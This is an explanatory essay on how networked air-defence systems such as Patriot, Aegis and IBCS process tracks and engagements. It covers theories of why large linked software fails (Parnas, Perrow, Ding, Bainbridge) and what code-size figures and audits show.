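# Software complexity and opacity in networked automated air-defence systems

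## How networked air-defence systems work

An air-defence system combines sensors, software, crew and weapons to find, identify and engage aircraft, drones or missiles. These systems range from a gun that protects a single warship to missile batteries that defend cities and armies. At least 89 states operate air-defence systems, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

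Software carries out most of the steps between the first radar echo and the launch of a missile. Many systems also exchange data by radio, so one unit can act on what another has detected. This raises the questions of whether operators and developers understand these systems well enough to control them, and whether testing can show that the systems are safe. The answers depend on what the software does at each step and how much of it the crew can see.

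Most of the public record is American. The best-documented system is Patriot, a ground-based missile system, because the US Army has released manuals that describe its consoles switch by switch. Those manuals date from 1987 to about 2000, and the Army has issued newer software since, so details of the displays will have changed. Russian or Chinese practice may differ altogether.

### The Patriot battery and its crew

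The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) described Patriot as the first "fully automated, software-driven" American air-defence artillery weapon. A battery connects one radar, a truck-mounted control station and up to eight launchers. A battalion has up to six batteries and coordinates them from its own control station.

During a battle, the control station is the only part of the battery with people in it. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a crew of three. The tactical control officer protects friendly aircraft and talks to the battalion. The tactical control assistant readies the launchers and presses the firing switch. A communications operator handles reports and keeps the log.

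Before any of this starts, the crew must enter data into the computer. The U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* lists these data: the battery's location, the terrain that blocks its radar, the areas to watch, priorities, launch zones and "engagement doctrines" (rules for when and how to fire). The battalion supplies some of them. Because the data guide the later steps, the crew and its headquarters have partly decided what will happen to an aircraft before it appears.

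### From first echo to intercept

When an unidentified aircraft enters a Patriot battery's sector, the radar can detect it without any action by the crew. The antenna does not rotate. Instead, the computer steers the beam electronically and controls each radar action, switching between searching, tracking targets and guiding missiles. The operators' console shows a map with sector boundaries, range rings and masked terrain. Operators can narrow the zone the radar covers, reduce the radar's power, switch it off or turn on anti-jamming measures.

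A single echo gives an object's position at one instant. The software joins successive echoes into a track, its running estimate of one object's position and motion, and stores it under a track number. The crew then works with the track, which appears as a symbol on the screen. An operator moves a cursor to the symbol, selects it with a "hook" key, and can then call up the object's altitude, threat level, flight path history and a table of data. The operator can also drop the track.

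Another unit may already be following the same aircraft and reporting it over a data link, a radio network that carries tracks, identities and orders. The software then has to determine whether the two reports describe one object, a step called correlation. A typical program projects both tracks to the same moment, compares their position, height, speed and heading, and merges them if the differences fall within set limits. The crew sees the result as one symbol or two. They can query the other unit by voice, but a wrong merge can look like ordinary traffic and give them no reason to do so.

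The next step is identification, where the crew has the most influence. The main tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and civil airliners do not carry the encrypted military version, Mode 4. The Pentagon also had concerns about Mode 4. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four services, followed a November 2001 instruction to strengthen Mode 4 procedures and capabilities.

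According to Bode and Watts, the software also checks the object's path and speed against engagement zones that take account of civilian routes and friendly flights. In 1987 Patriot could label a track friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile. The operator can order another IFF challenge, change the IFF settings or assign an identity by hand.

Whether the battery may fire on an aircraft with a given label depends on an order called the weapon control status. Under "weapons hold", the battery fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any target not positively identified as friendly. The same unknown aircraft, on the same track, is therefore fairly safe under the first two statuses and a permissible target under the third.

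If the track becomes a candidate for engagement, the software compares it with the other candidates and determines which targets are threatening and in what order to engage them. This ranking follows parameters that people entered earlier. The console can display threat levels and the points where an interceptor would meet each target. The operator can put an "engage hold" on a track, which bars an automatic launch against it.

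The software then selects a launcher and calculates the missile's first turn. The crew decides which launchers are ready to fire and whether to fire one missile and check the result, fire missiles with a set delay between them, or fire two as fast as possible.

After launch, the radar picks up the missile, and the computer on the ground steers it close to the target. For the final approach, the 1997 manual describes a method called track-via-missile. The radar illuminates the target, the missile receives the reflections and relays its measurements, and the ground computer sends back steering commands until intercept. The crew does not steer the missile but can still destroy it in flight with "hold fire". "Cease fire" stops further launches and lets a missile already in flight continue.

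### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, the software prepares each engagement, but an operator must approve it by pressing a switch. In automatic mode, the system carries out each engagement unless an operator overrides it. Operators choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures.

Patriot has a separate setting for identification, which can also be automatic or manual and is easy to confuse with the engagement mode. A crew in semi-automatic engagement mode presses the switch to approve a shot, but may be acting on an identity that the software assigned to the object.

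Bode and Watts argue that the distinction between approving and vetoing an attack can disappear in practice. When the system works at machine speed, an operator who formally has to approve an attack has only a few moments to object to it. They conclude that human control over some targeting decisions has become "meaningless", and they support a treaty to limit autonomous weapons. This conclusion is open to dispute, since a veto is still a form of control. Their point about time is harder to dispute, and ballistic missiles are the clearest example.

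A missile with a range R of 300 kilometres flies for about 250 seconds if it follows the arc that needs the least launch speed. This estimate ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. The flight time is √(2R/g) and the launch speed is √(gR), or about 1.7 kilometres per second, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²). At that speed the missile covers 100 kilometres in about one minute, while an airliner at 250 metres per second takes nearly seven.

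The system must track and classify a ballistic missile, launch an interceptor and reach the target between detection and impact. This may leave an operator only seconds to read the display, question it and check. The operator also has less to check, because a ballistic missile has no transponder to challenge and is identified mainly by its steep, fast path. The Army's answer, in the 1997 manual, was automated operation against such missiles "with capability for human intervention".

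This is a reasonable way to deal with the shortage of time, but it relies heavily on correct classification. Once the software has labelled a track as a missile, the crew has only as long to respond as they would for a missile, whatever the object really is. Graves and colleagues note that in 2003 Patriot misclassified two friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, and both engagements ended in friendly-fire deaths.

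### Linking systems together

A Patriot battery can fight alone, but it usually works as part of a network. Around 2000, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, neighbouring Patriot battalions exchanged selected information at only 1,200 bits per second. A battalion could also join Link 16, a secure, jam-resistant data link that aircraft, ships and ground units share by taking turns to transmit. Link 16 messages have fixed formats. A unit that receives a track over the link generally gets the sender's estimate and label, but not all the radar measurements behind them.

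Aegis is the US Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers. It connects a ship's radars, guns, several families of missile, electronic-warfare equipment and sonar, according to *Aegis Modernization Program*, a fiscal-year 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E. The Navy updates Aegis in numbered versions of its software and hardware, called baselines. It plans six deliveries within one current build alone. Ships with the newer SPY-6 radar need Baseline 10, which has a different architecture. Ships that sail together can therefore run different versions.

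The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) connects the radars of several ships and other units. Unlike an ordinary data link, which sends finished tracks, CEC sends raw sensor measurements and merges them into shared tracks good enough to fire on. A ship can therefore prepare to engage a target that its own radar detects poorly or not at all, but the accuracy of its picture depends partly on other units' sensors.

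On land, the Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects different radars and launchers through common command software. Previously, a battery's radar, control station and launchers came as one package. DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)* describes a platoon that uses IBCS, with four launchers, a Sentinel radar, an operations centre running the software and at least one network relay. The interceptor receives target updates in flight, and Patriot units can join the same network. A new radar for Patriot's interceptors will also share its data through IBCS, according to DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*.

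The military case for networking is strong. A launcher can use whichever radar has the best view, and a battery can still track targets after losing one radar. But each system also comes to depend on the data, timing or software version of another to work correctly. A crew whose own equipment is working may therefore have a false picture because of a fault in a unit it cannot see.

### What the crew supervises, and what it can understand

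The crew's job in these systems is supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated system and stepping in when needed instead of doing the task themselves. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) breaks the job down for air defence: the operator has to understand how the mission, the settings and the crew's roles fit together, set the system up accordingly, read its data correctly, respond, and adapt when conditions change. Each part requires some knowledge of how the software behaves.

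Operators without that knowledge are more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other evidence. Observers can find it hard to distinguish this bias from justified trust, because a crew may do exactly the same thing whether the identification it accepts is correct or wrong.

A system is opaque when its crew or engineers cannot tell, from what they can see, why it classified, merged or engaged a track. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm they could do to a mission. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works first. A soldier may know which settings to change after a given message without knowing how the change affects the system's performance. The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group.

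Engineers have more information to work with, and how much more depends on the kind of software. In conventional, rule-based code, a person wrote every instruction, so an engineer with the source code and a full recording could in principle trace why a track became "hostile". In practice, the program may be too large for anyone to understand as a whole, and its output depends on hidden state, meaning stored values that the display does not show. These can include set-up data, earlier messages from other units and the time since the computer started. Software can be this hard to trace even on a low-powered computer. The Patriot computer described in the 1997 manual had two processors, a 6-megahertz clock and 512K of main memory.

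Machine-learned components are opaque for a different reason than conventional code. They classify using millions of numerical values set by training on examples, so there may be no written rule for an engineer to find, even with unlimited time and a perfect recording. More documentation and better logs help a good deal with conventional code but much less with these components.

The term "artificial intelligence" is often used for both rule-based automation and machine learning. Bode and Watts quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that many American weapons had contained artificial intelligence 15 to 20 years earlier. He was probably including older, rule-based automation. The systems in the public accident record, which begins in the late 1980s, were also mostly rule-based, so those accidents are evidence about large conventional programs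 and only indirectly about machine learning.

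## Theories of why large, linked software systems fail

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that, for one very ambitious system, even careful engineers could not find the errors before a battle, although people write every rule in conventional software. Other researchers have looked for the causes of failure outside the code: in the links between parts, the organisation that runs the system, the way the military buys it, or the job that automation leaves to the crew.

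### Parnas's argument against trusting missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", was a research programme for sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Parnas sat on a panel that advised the programme on "battle management", the software that would track targets and assign weapons to them. He resigned in June 1985 and published the essays he sent with his resignation as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft and had no general objection to weapons research.

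He starts from a difference between software and most other things that engineers build. A beam or an analogue circuit behaves continuously, so a small change in input causes a correspondingly small change in output. Engineers can test it at a few points and rely on the results in between. Suppose a beam bends by at most L millimetres for each extra tonne of load, and engineers test it at loads d tonnes apart. Every load in the tested range is within d/2 tonnes of a tested load, so the bending differs from the value measured there by at most L × d/2 millimetres.

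At many points, a program takes one path or another depending on whether a value exceeds a limit, so a test on one side of the limit reveals little about how the program behaves on the other. For example, when an air-defence system correlates reports, it combines two that fall just inside the limits into one track but keeps two that fall just outside them separate.

A system without continuity can still be trustworthy if it has few enough states for engineers to test them all. (A state is one combination of all the values the system holds.) Computer hardware has a great many states, but manufacturers build most of it from copies of small circuits, and they can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has far more states and little repetition. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no values has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take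 about 40 trillion years.

Parnas considered two remedies. Programmers can divide the software into small modules and analyse each one, but he thought people could not grasp all the conditions that arise when the modules interact. Programmers can also use mathematical logic to prove that a program meets its specification. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof does not help if the specification is wrong.

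He accepted that people rely on large programs every day, and wrote that they can because programming is a "trial and error craft". Companies release software once the rate of new errors has fallen to an acceptable level, and users find more. Military software became reliable in the same way. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to make changes, and left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam.

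SDI would have had no such period of correction. Its programmers would have had to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack, and could not have known which sensors, weapons and radio links would still be working. Nobody could have tested the system under realistic conditions before its first battle, and that battle would have been too short for repairs. Parnas summarized the problem in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) by saying that actual use could never verify that the software was correct.

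*"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) points out that the argument does not depend on the number of lines of code. It compares the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) with five other computer applications, including a nuclear power plant, the space shuttle and a fighter jet. The comparison covers six properties that make design and testing harder, such as strict time limits and an adversary who tries to fool the system. Only SDI has all six, and the fighter jet comes closest.

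Air-defence software is easier to test and correct than SDI's would have been. Crews fire at targets in trials, armies have used Patriot in several wars, and engineers can fix the software between battles. But an enemy still chooses the conditions of each attack, and each new baseline or combination of units brings some conditions that nobody has met before. If Parnas is right, serious errors should appear mainly when a system first operates under such conditions.

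### The Eastport reply: loose coordination and testing in parts

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, concluded instead in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that technology available within several years would be good enough for the software. They agreed with Parnas, however, that software technology faced "relatively inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and that a full-scale test was impossible short of war.

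The panel proposed changing the design of the whole defence to make the software simpler. It criticised contractors who had designed the sensors and weapons first and expected battle management to account for less than five per cent of the cost. These contractors had closely followed an earlier study that described a central file of all tracks. The panel preferred a hierarchy in which small "battle groups" of satellites made local decisions and passed summaries upwards.

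The panel argued that a missile defence does not need the kind of consistency that a bank needs in its record of every transaction. If two groups fire at the same missile, the defence wastes a shot. The panel estimated that tight coordination, which prevents such waste and closes gaps in coverage, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent.

Loose coordination would also make testing easier. The panel compared the defence with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody can test all at once either. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume a similar proportion of hits in a real attack, within a wide margin of error, provided that failures are independent. This is a reasonable approach because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

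If failures are not independent, a success rate measured on single missiles can mislead badly. Suppose 100 missiles each have an 80 per cent chance of success and fail independently. About 80 will succeed, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. Now suppose instead that the only possible failure is a shared fault that appears on one occasion in five and disables every missile. The average is still 80, but every missile fails in one attack in five. Tests of single missiles on separate occasions would show the same success rate in both cases.

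The number of tests a network needs also depends on whether its units affect one another. If ten units have 1,000 relevant states each and do not affect one another, testers can test each unit separately, for a total of 10,000 tests. If each unit's behaviour can depend on the states of all the others, there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, combinations of states.

Parnas argues that the parts still depend on one another, for reasons he gave in his essays before the panel reported. The sensors and weapons would each have their own large programs, and different teams would change them at different times. A change at the interface between two programs can force further changes in both. He had seen software cope well with partial failures only when the failures were predictable, rare and statistically independent, and the system had spare capacity and flexible deadlines, none of which would be true in an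 enemy attack.

The panel's own design still required tight coordination for central command and for combining data on a target from several sensors. The battle groups would probably also have run copies of the same program, so an error in one copy could have been present in all of them.

The panel proposed to look for such problems by running large simulations and by feeding simulated data through the deployed system. John McCarthy (1985), a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that simulated battles could be more complex and stressful than a real attack, and that computer science gave the system's critics no basis for predicting failure. A simulation can put a heavier load on the software than an enemy would, but it is less useful for testing how the software handles surprises, because the people who write it may share the programmers' false assumptions about the enemy.

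Parnas debated the question with Charles Seitz, a member of the panel, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. Bowyer sums up the exchange as "We can't test it" against "We can build it", and judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas. That summary is a little unfair to the panel, whose written report includes a plan for testing. Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, complained that Parnas was responding to his own concerns instead of their report. Nobody built the system, so neither side's prediction was tested directly.

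Parnas's argument is stronger for closely linked units, and the panel's is stronger for units that can work alone. Present-day air defence includes both. CEC is tightly coordinated, because each ship's picture draws on other ships' raw measurements. A battery that receives finished tracks over a data link but can fight without them is closer to the panel's design, although it can still receive a wrongly labelled track.

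### Normal accidents

Parnas and the panel were mainly concerned with software errors. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults, none of them serious alone, can combine to make a system fail disastrously. His theory depends on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling when one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for stopping the sequence.

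Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that tight coupling and complexity require different kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central authority, because a small mishap can grow into a disaster before people have time to confer, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand how the system works. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet both demands, and that some accidents were therefore unavoidable. He called these accidents "normal", however rare they are, because they follow from the nature of the system.

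Ding gives the example of a false alarm in 1979, when American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack and the United States began measures to retaliate. He attributes the alarm to an almost unpredictable coincidence, in which data from a training tape entered the system at the same time as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station.

Networked air defence appears to have both of the properties that Perrow blames for accidents, complex interactions and tight coupling, since crews depend on equipment they cannot see and have little time. His theory therefore implies that linking systems creates new kinds of accident even if every unit passes its own tests. It also implies that an extra safety device can do harm if it adds new interactions.

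### High-reliability organisations

A group of scholars who studied organisations with unusually good safety records disagreed that such accidents are unavoidable. Their evidence included the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and its submarines, where crews work with dangerous and closely connected equipment. According to Ding, who reviews this work, they attributed these records to a commitment to safety, a habit of learning from failures and respect for expertise.

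They also responded to Perrow's dilemma about authority. They argued that a high-reliability organisation can switch between centralising decisions and leaving them to people on the spot, depending on the situation. Experienced front-line operators may bypass a procedure when they see it making matters worse. On this view, two crews with the same equipment can face very different risks.

It is uncertain how well these findings apply to air defence. Ding points out that in many of the military operations studied, such as flying outside combat, safety was protected from competing goals. An air-defence crew in wartime must weigh the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft against the risk of letting a missile through. Most air-defence crews also have much less experience to learn from, because they rarely fire at anything, while carrier crews launch and recover aircraft constantly.

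Operators who bypass procedures can make things worse if they do not understand the equipment. Ding cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's commander could not understand some of the navigation system's automated functions, so he was used to running it in a backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. This was a ship-handling accident, but an air-defence crew could make the same kind of mistake.

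### Accidents that begin in procurement

Ding, a political scientist, argues that both schools start too late because they concentrate on what military organisations do with a system after receiving it, when officials and contractors have already made many of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

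He calls his alternative software development lifecycle theory. It is mainly a criticism of the "waterfall" method, in which developers write the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the software in that order. The people who will operate the system usually comment near the end, when changes to the basic design are slow and expensive. Accidents become more likely in three ways:

- **Poor displays and controls.** The software may meet every written requirement and still confuse its users. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, told Ding that he found an early Patriot interface so sensitive in user tests that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway.
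- **Undiscovered hazards.** Developers who do not know how crews will use a system may not test it under those conditions.
- **Known hazards that remain.** Operators or testers report a danger, but by then the developers cannot easily remove it.

Ding's remedy is iterative development, in which users try early versions and developers repeatedly revise them. His example is software the US Air Force used to plan the 2021 airlift from Kabul. The Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run, developed it with frequent feedback from users. When there were more flights than the software could handle, the team made several fixes within 12 hours, and the operation went on to direct 2,627 flights. Ding notes that this was a single mission and that a failure would have had different consequences from those in his accident cases.

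He also applies the theory to the *McCain* collision and to the air-defence accidents of 1988 and 2003. These cases show how early decisions can contribute to an accident, but they cannot show how much the waterfall method raises the risk. Developers used some version of the method for most American military software, including software that never caused an accident, so its use in a system involved in an accident is weak evidence that it caused the accident.

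Views also differ on how to write requirements. Some defence project managers believe that strict requirements make systems safer. Parnas recommended a complete requirements document before design begins, and he showed on a Navy program that engineers could produce one. But he admitted that developers often cannot make the necessary decisions until they can "play with the system". This supports Ding's case for early trials, though testers still need written requirements to check the result against.

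### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a different problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers often automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable. They automate the easy, routine parts, which they understand well enough to program. The operator still has to handle the unusual cases, which are the hardest.

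Automation also takes away the practice operators need for those cases. People keep a skill by using it and seeing the results. An operator who takes over only when something goes wrong may be out of practice just when the task demands more than ordinary skill. Bainbridge suggested that this problem was hidden in early automated plants because their operators had learned the work when it was still manual, and that later operators would not have that experience.

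The operator's other job is to watch the system, and people are poor at watching for rare events. If designers gave a decision to the computer because it can weigh more information in less time than a person, even an alert operator cannot check that decision by doing the same work in parallel. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice from ordinary work. An organisation may be tempted to cut training when the automation seems to work well. She argued from other people's research, not her own experiments, and was not writing about missile crews. But her description closely fits supervisory control in air defence, because crews spend most of their time on routine traffic and may have seconds to deal with an exception.

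### What evidence would count against each theory

Ding compares lifecycle theory with the two older accident theories on four points:

| | Lifecycle theory | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main actors | Contractors and senior procurement officials | The military organisation that operates the system | The military organisation that operates the system |
| When the key decisions occur | During contracting and requirements, often a decade or more earlier | After delivery, in training and operations | In design and in later operations |
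| What software failure means | Developers did not use feedback from operators | Operators lacked the training to manage the software | Software made the system more complex and tightly coupled |
| What sets off the accident | A predictable problem that nobody fixed | A mistake that grew because operators did not maintain safety | A new and unexpected interaction between parts |

The last row is the most useful for interpreting an accident report. An accident supports lifecycle theory if developers or testers already knew about the fault and better training could not have made up for it. It supports normal accident theory if the parts worked as intended but combined in a way nobody foresaw. If other crews handled the same problem safely on the same equipment, high-reliability theory best explains the difference.

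Real accidents often have several of these features at once. Ding also argues that poor procurement can produce the complexity that Perrow described, or leave crews unable to work reliably. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to disprove, because he can count evidence for a rival theory as an indirect effect of procurement. A fair test would compare systems that involved users early with similar systems that involved them late. Lifecycle theory would be weakened if both groups had the same accident rate, or if most accidents came from hazards that no user could have noticed during development.

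Perrow's theory is difficult to disprove because it gives no date by which an accident must happen, so a long safe period is weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would be a finding that complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents no more often than simpler ones doing similar work, or that nearly all their accidents come from single faults that people already knew about.

High-reliability theory would lose support if experienced, well-trained crews with a strong safety culture had as many accidents as other crews on the same equipment, or if investigators often found that experts had increased the danger by bypassing procedures.

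Parnas's argument would look weaker if large new systems repeatedly worked the first time under conditions their testers had not covered. One success would prove little, since a single battle might not trigger the software's errors. The Eastport panel's position depends on whether tests of separate units predict how the whole network performs. Faults that spread between units, or that appear in every copy of a program at once, would count against it.

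Bainbridge's argument is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers can give some operators regular manual practice, have others only monitor, and then present both groups with a failure the automation cannot handle. If the operators who only monitored detected the failure and took over as well as those who had practised, the central part of her argument would be wrong.

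## How large the software is and what audits of its development show

Parnas and Perrow both expected trouble from systems with too many interactions for anyone to follow. Nobody can count those interactions directly in a working air-defence system, so engineers and auditors usually report the number of lines or instructions in its programs instead. They also record how late the software was and how often its requirements changed. These records show how a program grew, but they are only indirect evidence about its safety.

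### Published code sizes

Safeguard was a 1970s American system for defending missile bases against intercontinental ballistic missiles. *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975) counts Safeguard's software by type. The figures below for Aegis and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for the US Congress.

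The table has no comparable figures for Patriot, IBCS or THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles near the end of their flight). It therefore cannot show how much Army software has grown since Safeguard.

| System | Date of figure | Size | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, real-time software | 1975 | 735,000 instructions | Radar, missile and command programs, the operating system, and programs that simulated attacks | Brown and colleagues |
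| Safeguard, support software | 1975 | 580,000 source statements | Compilers, simulations and data analysis, mostly on commercial computers | Brown and colleagues |
| Safeguard, installation and maintenance software | 1975 | 830,000 instructions | Equipment tests and fault-finding | Brown and colleagues |
| Aegis | 1988 | About 2 million instructions | Ship combat software, with no breakdown | Office of Technology Assessment |
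| SDI battle management | 1988 | 2 to 30 times the largest existing systems | Forecasts for software that nobody had written | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Patriot, THAAD, IBCS | – | No comparable figure | – | – |

Safeguard's software was either about as large as that of Aegis or a third of its size, depending on what one counts. The programs that ran the radars, missiles and command centre, together with the operating system, came to 660,000 instructions. Safeguard's three totals add up to about 2.1 million, close to the figure for Aegis, but that sum mixes instructions with source statements, and most of it is software that would not have been used in battle.

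The SDI forecasts are even harder to use. The largest military systems of the time had about 3 million lines of code, so forecasts of 2 to 30 times that size mean 6 million to 90 million lines. Barry Boehm, who devised a widely used method for estimating software costs, told the Office of Technology Assessment that the estimates he knew could easily be wrong by a factor of three. That widens the range to between 2 million and 270 million lines, which is too wide for planning a budget or a schedule.

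### What a line count leaves out

A line of source code is a line of the text that programmers write. Another program, usually a compiler, translates it into instructions the computer can carry out. One line may become many instructions, so the same software can have a much higher count in instructions than in lines. The programming language and the programmer's skill also affect the count.

Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The software on the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft had at most 32,000 instructions, yet the Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of adapting it to a new missile at about $8 million, or about $250 for every instruction in the program, changed or not.

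Reused code distorts the count differently. If a team takes 900,000 lines from an older system and writes 100,000 new ones, the total of a million greatly overstates how much code the team wrote but is a fair measure of what it must now understand and maintain. With generated code, the count overstates the maintenance work too, because a tool can produce thousands of lines from a short table or diagram, and engineers normally maintain only the table or diagram.

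A line count usually leaves out configuration data too. The set-up data that a Patriot crew enters can change how the system treats an aircraft without any change to the code. A line count also understates the difficulty of the interfaces between programs. If every program exchanges data directly with every other, ten programs have 45 pairs to check and twenty have 190.

Size is still a rough guide to the difficulty of developing software. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Horning conjectured from personal experience that each tenfold increase in the size of software brings a new set of dominant problems. If he was right, engineers cannot simply scale up their plans from a smaller system, because they have not yet met the larger system's main problems.

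### From defect density to remaining faults

Engineers sometimes estimate the number of faults in a program from its defect density, or faults per thousand lines of code. In the 1980s, people who had designed and maintained AT&T's telephone switching systems told Congress that new software had about one error per thousand lines when it entered the network, despite rigorous testing. Their figure covers one company's products, and they cited it to argue that SDI's software would be unreliable.

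An air-defence program with 2 million lines of code and the same density of one fault per 1,000 lines would enter service with 2,000 faults. If engineers later removed 90 per cent of them without adding new ones, 200 would remain.

Corrections often add faults. If each correction introduces r new faults on average, engineers need N/(1 − r) corrections to clear N faults. With 2,000 faults and r = 0.2, they need 2,500 corrections. If r reaches 1, the number of faults stops falling. The Office of Technology Assessment describes old systems that reach this point after many changes and need rewriting. Developers had rewritten the Naval Tactical Data System, first built in the early 1960s, at least five times by 1988.

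The danger from software faults depends on how often each one causes a failure and what that failure does, so even an accurate count of remaining faults would not predict accidents. A fault causes a failure only when particular inputs arrive while the program is in a particular state, and most failures are harmless.

For example, suppose each of the 200 remaining faults appears once in 10 million hours of operation, and one appearance in 100 is dangerous. The combined rate is 200 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.01 per hour, or one dangerous failure in 5 million hours. Suppose a second program has a single fault, which appears once in 1,000 hours and is dangerous one time in ten. It fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, 500 times as often as the program with 200 faults.

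Nobody knows these rates for undiscovered faults, and they can change suddenly when a crew uses the system in a new way. An accident can also happen without any fault in this sense, if the software follows its requirements exactly and the requirements are wrong. A rising number of faults is a useful warning to project managers that the work is going badly, so Parnas overstated the case when he wrote in 1987 that error statistics "make excellent diversions but they do not matter". He was right, though, that a commander cannot judge from the number of faults whether to trust the system.

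### Growth and rework

Software often grows and changes a great deal before anyone uses it. The largest example in the American audits is the Future Combat System, an Army plan for a network of new vehicles, sensors and weapons. It linked many units through common software, though it was not an air-defence system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the software's projected size had almost tripled since 2003, to 95.1 million lines of code. By GAO's count, the next two largest defence programmes had 22.9 million and 24.5 million lines. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) traced some of the software problems to requirements. The developers of five major software packages reported that requirements had reached them late, poorly defined or not at all, so they had to redo work or postpone functions.

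Customers can cause rework on much smaller projects too. While developers were writing the combat software for the Navy's new DD 963 class of destroyers, the Navy added a requirement for active electronic warfare, then removed it a year later. On the first ship's maiden voyage, the captain reported that the ship could not do its job because of software faults. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the changes were a major cause, though probably not the only one.

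Late changes are expensive because later decisions depend on earlier ones. Boehm used data from Safeguard and several companies to estimate that correcting an error after delivery typically costs 100 times as much as correcting it while writing the requirements. Experienced developers at a 1987 workshop for the Office all agreed that work on missile-defence software should not begin without a clear statement of what the system had to do.

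Safeguard is a partial exception to this pattern. Its purpose changed in 1969 from protecting cities to protecting missile bases, and the government later cut the number of sites. Yet Brown and colleagues reported that the developers finished on schedule after 90 months and met the performance specifications. This is the developers' own account, and Safeguard never faced an attack, but their report is evidence that a large project can finish on schedule.

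### Audits of IBCS

IBCS is the clearest recent case in air defence because its main product is software. Radars and launchers from several other programmes will depend on it, so a software delay can delay them too.

In an audit conducted before the Army had decided to begin producing IBCS, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army had not adjusted the schedule after a late software delivery, according to Inside Defense. The Army could therefore have bought IBCS without fully demonstrating that the system could manage sensors and weapons. The inspector general recommended postponing the production decision, with more than $400 million at stake, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Should Postpone IAMD Initial Production Decision Until Testing Completes*.

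The Pentagon restricted the full audit to official use, so public records show the delay but not what the missing software was supposed to do. Delay is also weak evidence about safety, since a team may deliver late because it is repairing a dangerous fault, or meet its deadline by skipping some tests.

The Army has since split the programme, developing the hardware under the Pentagon's process for major programmes, which has formal reviews between phases, and the software under a process for frequent releases. DOT&E's fiscal year 2024 assessment, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense*, describes plans to add an annex to the test strategy each year. A test planned for 2025 was to cover new functions and fixes for problems found in earlier testing.

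Frequent releases are a reasonable response to Parnas's point that software improves through trial and error. Engineers can correct a fault within months instead of waiting years for the next version. But each release makes some earlier test evidence out of date, because testers examined a version that crews no longer use. How much of the evidence still applies depends on what the engineers changed and whether other parts of the program relied on it.

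GAO's *Army Modernization* (2025) examined seven Army air and missile defence efforts, including IBCS, and found that none fully followed the product development practices of leading companies. These companies develop products iteratively, as Ding recommends, and settle detailed requirements as they learn from prototypes. This approach is compatible with the 1987 workshop's conclusions, despite the apparent conflict, if developers make most of their changes on prototypes, before other software depends on them.

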